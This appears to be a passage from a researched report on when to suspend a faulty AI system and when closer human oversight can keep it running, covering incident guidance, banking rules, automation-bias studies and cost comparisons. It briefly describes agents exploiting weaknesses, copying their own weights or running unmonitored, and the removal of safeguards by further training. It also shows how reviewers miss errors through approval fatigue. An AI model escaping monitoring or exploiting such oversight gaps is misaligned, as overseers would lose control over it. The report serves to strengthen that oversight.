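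*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, gives more specific advice on AI agents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also suit deployers. They cover near misses as well as incidents, and they address the risk that a model might copy itself somewhere its developer cannot reach, which O'Brien and colleagues had called hypothetical. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to look for any channel through which an agent could copy its weights or keep running unmonitored. Besides closing the public service, staff suspending an agent may therefore also have to cancel its passwords, cut its network access and search for copies.

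Who does what remains less clear. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on the separate responsibilities of providers and their customers. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

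### What has to exist beforehand

One provision of NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), MANAGE 2.4, deals directly with suspension. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for using them. "Supersede" here means bypass.

The condition is broad, since a system can depart from its intended use without harming anyone. The benefits office's system would easily meet it, because nobody intended the system to refuse valid claims. But the framework is voluntary, so MANAGE 2.4 is a duty only for organisations that adopt the framework or whose contracts or regulators require it. MANAGE 2.4 also doesn't settle when to use the mechanism. NIST's playbook for the framework, as quoted in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*,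 suggests "protocols, resources, and metrics" for that decision. NIST is now revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

The mechanism has to work under pressure, and an organisation can only find out whether it does by trying it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover recovery and reporting as well as the initial response. A drill at the benefits office might reveal that the off switch stops new claims from entering the system but lets it finish the 800 already in the queue, and that refusal letters for those claims still go out overnight. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm, for example if it has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, so the switch may need to let some tasks finish or reverse them.

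Staff also need a list of everything that depends on the system. Suppose the city's schools use the benefits office's decisions to determine which children get free meals. If nobody has recorded that link, the office may not learn of it until children miss meals. Providers have the same problem on a larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers sort customers in advance into individuals, businesses and safety-critical users, so that they can contact the safety-critical users first.

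The fallback needs its own test. The office's caseworkers can serve as a fallback, but they can handle only 1,500 claims a week. A second AI system might handle more, though it could have the same fault or a different one. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a team that fell back on a model running on its own servers during a cyberattack. The team admitted it had never checked the model for hidden behaviour.

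Contracts can make a provider hesitate to suspend a system. A provider that promises 99.9 per cent availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for safety suspensions, partly to reduce the pressure to bring a dangerous model back early. They also recommend that contracts require safety-critical customers to maintain fallbacks. This does not guarantee a good fallback, as they acknowledge, but it does give customers warning.

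Finally, the plan has to name the people who may order each measure, and their deputies for nights and holidays.

### Why nobody can recall downloadable weights

All these measures assume that the provider controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework for this reason. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer without connecting to the developer, so the developer can't switch it off. The same is true of a stolen model.

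The developer can still delete the model from its website and publish a repaired version. But a recall would require everyone with a copy to cooperate, and people who want the faulty version for an attack have the least reason to do so. They can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

One partial exception is that many people use such models through hosting companies, which can stop offering them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that cloud companies could help detect harmful uses and shut them down, because most large-scale use of AI takes place on their machines. Withdrawing a faulty model from these services would reduce the number of people using it but would not affect copies on private servers. Contracts should also require business partners who hold a copy of a closed model's weights to follow the developer's suspension orders.

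A deployer can still suspend its own copy. If the benefits office ran a downloaded model, it could switch the model off that afternoon. But the developer could not switch off the copies in other offices, and might not know which offices had one. So a fault that can cause a catastrophe matters much more before the release of downloadable weights than before the release of a hosted model, because the developer cannot suspend every downloaded copy afterward.

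### How banks restrict a faulty model

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate, for instance, how many borrowers will fail to repay. They often have to keep using a flawed model while they rebuild it, because they cannot lend sensibly without an estimate.

From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance, SR 11-7, was that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and also rescinded related documents, including credit-scoring guidance from 1997.

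The Federal Reserve's newer *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is softer, and says that an underperforming model may warrant overlays (corrections that staff apply to a model's results), adjustment or redevelopment. It mentions limits on use and closer monitoring for a related case, in which an urgent business need makes a bank use a model before anyone has finished checking it. The same controls make sense during a repair.

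Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of self-employed borrowers will default, but 3 per cent do. While statisticians rebuild the model, the bank could multiply the model's predictions for that group by 1.5. It could also cap loans to self-employed people at £20,000, send larger applications to a loan officer, and compare predictions with repayments every month.

The overlay corrects the expected number of defaults, so for 1,000 such borrowers the bank now prepares for 30 instead of 20. It still doesn't know which borrowers will default, and for some purposes it doesn't need to. The benefits office does need to know which of its decisions are wrong, because it owes each claimant a correct one. If it knows only that about 180 of this week's 2,000 refusals are wrong, it can't tell whom to pay. Of the bank's methods, limits on use and manual decisions suit the office much better than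 overlays do.

The new guidance also has little force. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content.

To cover those, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for its examiners in November. OCC (2026) directs them to consider whether a bank can detect, contain and repair AI failures while keeping critical work going. The framework calls for stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, so a simple agent that can make payments may need tighter limits than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, had reported in June that examiners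 were already asking banks whether their AI systems had kill switches and who could step in during a failure, though without requiring particular practices.

### Before the system returns

Pressure to bring a system back starts on the day it stops. If the benefits office suspends only the refusals, it will have a backlog of 4,500 claims after three weeks. When the system returns, it will still pass caseworkers 1,000 claims a week, which leaves them time for about 500 others, so clearing the backlog would take nine weeks. The office should therefore write down its conditions for return before the growing backlog makes them look like obstacles.

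Engineers should first identify the cause. Suppose the system treats a missing payslip as proof of a false claim, which would explain the errors among people with irregular wages. Engineers can test that explanation by running otherwise identical claims with and without payslips. Knowing the cause also makes it easier to help people the system has already refused. Over ten weeks it will have refused 20,000 claims, far too many to reconsider quickly, but staff can start with the ones that had no payslip.

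With a large language model, engineers may never find a cause this precise. They might learn only that the fault disappeared after retraining. This is weaker evidence, because the fault may reappear when users phrase their requests differently. The model then needs wider testing, and perhaps a permanent restriction on the uses where the fault would do the most harm.

Someone who did not make the repair should test it. The engineers who made it know which examples they fixed and may test mostly those. The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. The tester should therefore be able to delay the system's return if they find a problem.

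The office can get much of its test material without extra work. While caseworkers decide the suspended claims, the repaired system can process the same claims without affecting the decisions, and the tester can compare the results. Caseworkers should decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, which might influence them. If the tester checks 300 claims that the system would have refused and finds that none were valid, the true error rate for refusals is probably below 1 per cent. The tester should also draw a separate sample of people with irregular wages, because a good average could hide a fault that still affects them.

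The search should then widen to related faults. If the system misreads a missing payslip, it may also misread a missing tenancy agreement or medical certificate. Other offices that use the same software should check for these faults too. O'Brien and colleagues also want tests for any new problems the repair has caused.

A suspended system can return gradually. O'Brien and colleagues compare AI suspensions with the pauses in COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. The independent safety board could recommend that a trial restart, stay stopped, or restart slowly with more testing. Restarting can be cumbersome. One of AstraZeneca's trials needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue.

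The office could start by giving the repaired system a random 5 per cent of claims, or 300 a week. The system would refuse about 100 of these, and caseworkers would decide each of them afresh before any letter went out. The office could agree to stop again if three or more of those refusals were wrong. If the repair had failed and the error rate was still 9 per cent, the office would detect the failure in the first week more than 99 per cent of the time. If the rate had fallen to 1 per cent, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm, which seems acceptable. The office could then move to a quarter of claims, and later to all of them.

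Closer monitoring should continue for a fixed period after the full return, perhaps three months. Someone then has to review the results at the end of that period and decide whether to relax the checks. The fixed end date also prevents the checks from lapsing unnoticed when the staff who run them move to other work. Whether people can keep reviewing a system's decisions carefully for that long is a separate problem.

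The decision to return the system to service should be in writing and should name the person who made it, the evidence, the residual risk and the results that would trigger another suspension. One of the ten practices for agents from NIST, NSA and CISA is that developers verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for the return of a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

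Some systems will not meet the conditions. The written decision should then be to retire the system, and the office should announce this instead of extending the suspension month after month. The office would need to hire caseworkers or buy a replacement, and to keep the old system's records for claimants who are still appealing.

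## Can closer human oversight make a faulty system safe enough to keep running?

Most organisations would rather have people check a faulty system than switch it off, because work can continue without a fallback. Checking is sometimes enough, depending mainly on whether the reviewers can spot the fault. Researchers have found some reviewers who corrected many of a system's mistakes and others who missed almost nine in ten.

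### Approval, sampling and live monitoring

The three kinds of human oversight (approving, reviewing and watching) catch different faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual labels for similar roles: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "over the loop" reviews overall performance, and one "on the loop" monitors and steps in.

| Form of oversight | Faults it can catch | Faults it cannot catch |
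|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Errors that a reviewer can recognise in a single case | Patterns across many cases; harmful plans made up of harmless-looking steps |
| Review of a sample afterwards | Patterns, error rates and shared causes | Most individual errors; very rare failures; harm that nobody can undo |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Sudden changes and visibly dangerous behaviour | Steady errors that look normal; harm that happens faster than a person can react |

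Only approval can reliably protect the individual claimant at the benefits office. A caseworker who sees that a missing payslip has an innocent explanation can stop the refusal letter before it goes out. But caseworkers who check only refusals won't find claims the system wrongly approved. Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time can also miss harm that results from several steps together. An agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload a file, and each step could look routine to someone who doesn't connect them.

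Suppose the office instead has an experienced caseworker recheck 100 of the week's 2,000 refusals after the letters have gone out. The caseworker will find about nine wrong ones, and the other 171 or so wrongly refused people will hear nothing. The recheck is useful for finding what the nine have in common. SNAP, the American food-stamp programme, has quality-control reviews of this kind. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used the results to identify common mistakes, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions.

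Someone watching the office's weekly totals would notice if refusals jumped from 2,000 to 3,000. They would probably not notice a system that had wrongly refused 180 people every week since it was installed, because those errors would already be part of the usual total. The monitor also has to act before the harm is done, which nobody at Knight Capital managed to do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are becoming harder to monitor.

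### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for deciding who gets public benefits, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026.

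As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

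The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker approves a mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

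Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the right powers, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Knowing about automation bias also does little to prevent it. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

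### How often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

One of the clearest experiments is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. The researchers had invented the AI's suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold in a working hospital.

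Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second figure includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the other three was presumably about twice the overall drop.

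The experiment closest to the benefits office comes from Gosciak and colleagues, who recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 had no help and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent. On easy questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so the caseworkers often gave up answers they would probably have got right on their own.

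Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 per cent. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, so a general instruction to be more sceptical might reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Even the least accurate chatbots raised average scores by 8 percentage points, so a flawed system is not necessarily worse than none. That average gain does not help someone who loses benefits because of a wrong answer that the caseworker would have avoided without the chatbot. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, whereas at work they could have checked the policy manual.

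In software, reviewers may face hundreds of decisions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in coding sessions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

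The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result while replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, people seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about a long run of small ones. According to Anthropic, ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, though some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety.

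Human review can also become less common without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, although that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among the group they call "fleet operators", the rate was below 30 per cent.

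Less review does not always mean more bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. After an AI-written change, engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within a week than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The researchers call this result suggestive because they could not match the fixes to the changes.

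### Why some reviewers do much better

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 it gave the staff who screen these calls a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be taken into care or be the subject of another report. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", so a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to calculate scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

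The screeners often went against the wrong scores. They sent 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory to investigation, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher to investigation, and around 30 per cent of the rest.

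These results are encouraging, but the screeners still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Some of those cases may have deserved investigation for reasons the score didn't capture. Many of the scoring errors were also small. The screeners corrected individual cases, but there is no sign that their corrections revealed the fault itself. An organisation that relies on approvals therefore also needs someone to look for patterns in what reviewers override. The researchers suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

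De-Arteaga and colleagues think three things probably helped the screeners: they could look at the county's own records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them; they had time to do so; and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have only ever worked with a score might do worse.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the skill but little except the mammogram to check the suggestion against. In another experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that contextual information unavailable to the AI improved the radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. But they also wrongly treated the AI's prediction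 and their own information as independent evidence. A reviewer who does this can take agreement with the AI as confirmation when the same image has misled both.

Even a good reviewer can't see some faults. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. This isn't very surprising, since one woman's rejected application looks much the same whether or not the system rejects too many women. Some of the professionals also had their own biases, which closer attention to the system would not have corrected.

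Human overseers may miss an AI's errors even when they see the results. DHInsights reports on a 2026 study in which doctors decided whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had misclassified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment did nothing, and the doctors failed to notice this despite seeing that patients had not healed.

Oversight also depends on how much effort reviewers put in. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task, and those who had to type in a corrected value made fewer corrections. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus payment made no meaningful difference. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Reviewers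 will therefore be least careful with a system's confident errors, which most need checking.

How well reviewers correct an AI's error can also depend on the error's direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which was attributed to either a person or an AI. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the right one if it was attributed to an AI rather than a person. Wrongly refusing someone benefits is also a harsh error, though nobody has shown that caseworkers react as these experts did.

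Automation bias may also depend on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. All four that found no bias had experts doing something close to their real jobs, and the studies with experts and realistic tasks that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern, since the radiologists did badly even though the task was familiar.

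Two field trials are consistent with the survey. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 child-protection cases and gave staff an algorithm's assessment in some of them. Staff shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. Neither trial planted errors, so they show only that people can work sensibly with a useful tool, which is easier than catching a faulty tool's mistakes.

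### When an oversight rule protects the system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The rules also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to justify or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision.

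The danger is probably greatest just after a critical finding. Telling a regulator that a caseworker now checks every refusal is reassuring and costs the software company nothing, but it may also reduce the pressure to repair the system. If the caseworkers then approve most of the bad refusals, as they did before the audit, the office will have changed little except who is responsible for the errors.

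Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect. The Allegheny screeners are evidence against the stronger claim that human review never works, but Green's main proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Under the proposal, an agency would have to provide evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and the public would review this evidence before the system came into use. The agency could not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with a human checking it.

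An office that has to decide what to do by Monday can't wait for a public review, but it can gather some evidence within days by testing its own reviewers. Until it has done that, it should hold back the refusals rather than assume that the new checks work.

### What the reviewers need

For closer oversight to work, reviewers must first be able to recognise the particular fault. "The system treats a missing payslip as proof of a false claim, so look at every refusal where there is no payslip" is a much better instruction than "Check refusals carefully". Specific warnings have some experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy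 and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the verdicts of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could be as small as 1.4 points.

Reviewers who are warned about one fault may stop looking for others, so the office should keep rechecking a random sample of all decisions, including approvals. If the auditor knows that 9 per cent of refusals are wrong but not why, nobody can tell reviewers what to look for. Having people approve each request is hopeless for the provider with the disconnected filter, because the overnight service handled 200,000 requests in five weeks and it takes a specialist to tell a dangerous biology question from an ordinary one.

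Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. If the caseworker's screen shows only the system's summary, "income not declared", the caseworker has no way to tell whether it is wrong. The caseworker should be able to open the original documents, look up tax records and telephone the claimant. It is better still if the caseworker decides before seeing the system's proposal, but that takes nearly as long as working without the system.

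Many plans for closer oversight will fail because reviewers don't have enough time. The office's caseworkers have time for only about 500 claims a week beyond those the system already passes them. If deciding a claim takes 40 minutes, spreading that time over 2,000 proposed refusals allows ten minutes for each, which is far more than eleven seconds. But if a proper check takes twenty minutes, the caseworkers can review only 1,000 refusals, and the office must not send out the other 1,000 until they have been reviewed. Whether this is still better than suspending the refusals altogether depends on how much harm delays and errors cause.

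Reviewers' authority to reject a system's proposals depends partly on how easy it is to use. In many systems a reviewer can accept a proposal with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. If Beck and colleagues' result carries over, this extra work will reduce the number of rejections. The office could require a written reason for accepting as well as rejecting. Managers should also stop counting overrides against the staff who make them, and stop setting targets that staff can meet only by agreeing with the system.

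Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to, because the same plausible summary will often mislead both reviewers into missing the same wrongful refusals. If each reviewer misses a quarter of them, the two together would miss about 6 per cent if their misses were unrelated, and more if they overlap. A second reviewer who has seen the first one's sign-off adds much less than one who checks the case separately. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches at least requires each person to verify the match separately.

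The last condition is that someone tests the reviewers with planted errors. Airports test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray scans of harmless bags. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that human overseers should have to pass tests, citing a safety driver who grew complacent within 20 minutes. Such tests are still unusual. One of the researchers behind the marking experiment says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

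The benefits office can test its reviewers with the 36 wrongly refused claims that the audit found. It can change the names, mix these claims with a larger number of correct refusals and put them all in the reviewers' queue. Without the correct refusals, a reviewer who overturned every decision would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which claims are tests, and someone has to remove the test claims before any letters go out. The office should repeat the test every week or two with fresh cases, adding some to the queue late in the day, when reviewers are likely to be less attentive.

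If the reviewers catch 27 of the 36, or 75 per cent, they will miss about 45 of the 180 wrongful refusals each week, although with so few test cases the true number could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 75. The office can then compare this residual risk with the harm that a suspension would do. If the reviewers catch only 5, about 155 people a week will still be wrongly refused, and the office should suspend the refusals.

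## How can suspension and closer oversight be weighed against each other?

Suspension and closer oversight both cause losses every day until the repair is complete. An organisation that can estimate those losses, even roughly, can work out how good its reviewers need to be, which is more useful than debating whether people can oversee AI in general.

### Comparing the daily costs

Suppose a system makes N decisions a day and a fault harms people in a share p of them, with an average loss of L each time. Running the system unchanged costs N × p × L a day. If reviewers catch a share c of the harmful decisions, the remaining harm is N × p × L × (1 − c), and the reviewers' work costs k a day. Suspension costs S, the daily net loss from doing without the system. S includes extra staff, harm from delays and the fallback's own mistakes, minus whatever the organisation saves by not running the system.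 Closer oversight is cheaper when:

N × p × L × (1 − c) + k < S

Suppose a national benefits agency, much larger than the office in the earlier examples, uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, losing an average of €500 on each error. Suspending the system would cost €70,000 a day. Spending three minutes reviewing each decision would take 500 hours a day and cost €15,000 at €30 an hour.

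| Catch rate | Wrong decisions missed each day | Loss from them | Review cost | Total for oversight | Cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | €70,000 | €15,000 | €85,000 | Suspension |
| 45% | 110 | €55,000 | €15,000 | €70,000 | Neither |
| 60% | 80 | €40,000 | €15,000 | €55,000 | Oversight |

Closer oversight and suspension cost the same if reviewers catch 45 per cent of the errors. Running the system unchanged would cost €100,000 a day, so the agency should act. But reviewers who catch less than 15 per cent of the errors cost more than they save. Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, would have fallen just short of that threshold.

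The review also needs about 63 people, even if each of them reviews for eight hours a day without a break. An agency that can spare only 20 people can check 3,200 decisions a day, and would have to hold back the other 6,800 or send them out unchecked.

Giving reviewers more time should improve the catch rate, but at ten minutes per decision the agency needs 208 people and €50,000 a day, and the break-even catch rate rises to 80 per cent. Knowing where the errors are helps more. If all the harmful errors are among 3,000 refusals, checking only those for three minutes each takes 19 people and costs €4,500 a day, and the break-even rate falls to about 35 per cent.

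The formula leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, and each mistake also costs €500, that adds €49,000 a day. Oversight at a 60 per cent catch rate would then cost €104,000 a day, far more than suspension. The need to measure how often reviewers make this mistake is another reason to include correct decisions in any test with planted errors.

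### Where the formula fails

The agency may not know p well enough to choose. An auditor who finds 8 wrong decisions in a random sample of 400 will estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 1 to 4 per cent. At 1 per cent, even running the system unchanged is cheaper than suspension. At 4 per cent, oversight with a 60 per cent catch rate costs €95,000 a day and suspension is clearly better. Suspension becomes the better choice above 2.75 per cent. A sample of 2,000 with the same error rate would just about rule out a true rate that high, so a few more days of checking might settle the choice.

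The error rate may also vary over time. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed records of AI agents at work and found that statistical models that included an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may then make its next diagnosis worse. The researchers call this evidence exploratory.

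When errors cluster on certain days, suspending the system only on those days can cost much less than reviewing every day. Suppose the agency's error rate is 0.5 per cent on nine days out of ten and 15.5 per cent on the tenth, which averages 2 per cent. Reviewing every day at a 60 per cent catch rate still costs an average of €55,000 a day. Suspending the system on the bad days and reviewing on the others would cost €29,500. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a policy that switched between human and AI control as errors accumulated also did better than leaving either in charge throughout. But their model assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly, whereas a benefits agency may discover wrongful refusals only on appeal, weeks later.

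Catastrophic harm is a more basic problem, because the formula treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss like any other expected loss. The expected loss from the AI provider's disconnected filter was £200,000 over three weeks, or about £9,500 a day. If closing the overnight service would cost £20,000 a day, the formula favours leaving it open and risking 100,000 deaths, based on a guessed probability. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar weakness. It defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

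Aviation regulators also set risk limits that no benefit can offset. When someone finds a fault in an airliner already in service, America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) multiplies the expected number of occurrences by the chance that one leads to an accident and by the severity, much as the formula above does. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes a further guideline. If the fault gives each person on board more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per flight-hour, the aircraft should not carry passengers even briefly, however much the airline loses. These are guidelines for engineers, and only the head of the FAA can decide to ground an aircraft.

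The FAA calculates risk to individuals separately because the total for a small fleet can look acceptable even when the people on board are in serious danger. The benefits agency has a similar problem, because the people who bear the losses may gain nothing from the system. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 daily claimants have irregular wages, and they receive 150 of the 200 wrong decisions. Their risk of a wrong decision is 30 per cent, while everyone else gets a quick decision with a risk of about 0.5 per cent. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, claimants with irregular wages still face a 12 per cent risk, yet the system could keep running under the formula because the total is low. The agency could set a limit for every group, perhaps 5 per cent, and suspend the system for any group above it. Compensation would shift only the reversible part of the loss to the agency.

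Finally, the formula compares costs for a single day, but repairs can take much longer. Suspension becomes cheaper if tired reviewers' catch rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent, which raises the cost of oversight to €75,000 a day, or if the agency trains temporary caseworkers and S drops to €50,000. The agency needs to redo the calculation every week or two. It also has little financial reason to hurry the repairs, because at a 60 per cent catch rate it pays €15,000 a day for reviewers while claimants lose €40,000.

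### How the 737 MAX kept flying

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Wrong data from one sensor had caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA responded with a form of closer human oversight, ordering airlines to give pilots instructions for recognising and stopping the fault while Boeing worked on the software.

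The FAA had some evidence that this would work. On the flight before the crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had encountered the fault, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The FAA (2022) concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could do the same. But this was one success, and the next crew to encounter the fault had crashed.

FlightGlobal reports that the FAA completed a formal risk analysis on 3 December 2018. The analysis projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's 30- to 40-year life if nobody fixed the fault, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying because it expected a quick software fix. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. A document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019),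 drawing on Ethiopia's preliminary report, says the pilots had cut off the electric trim as the emergency checklist instructed. They had recognised the fault, but taking the prescribed step did not prevent the crash. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, and its updates describe a safety review that took 20 months.

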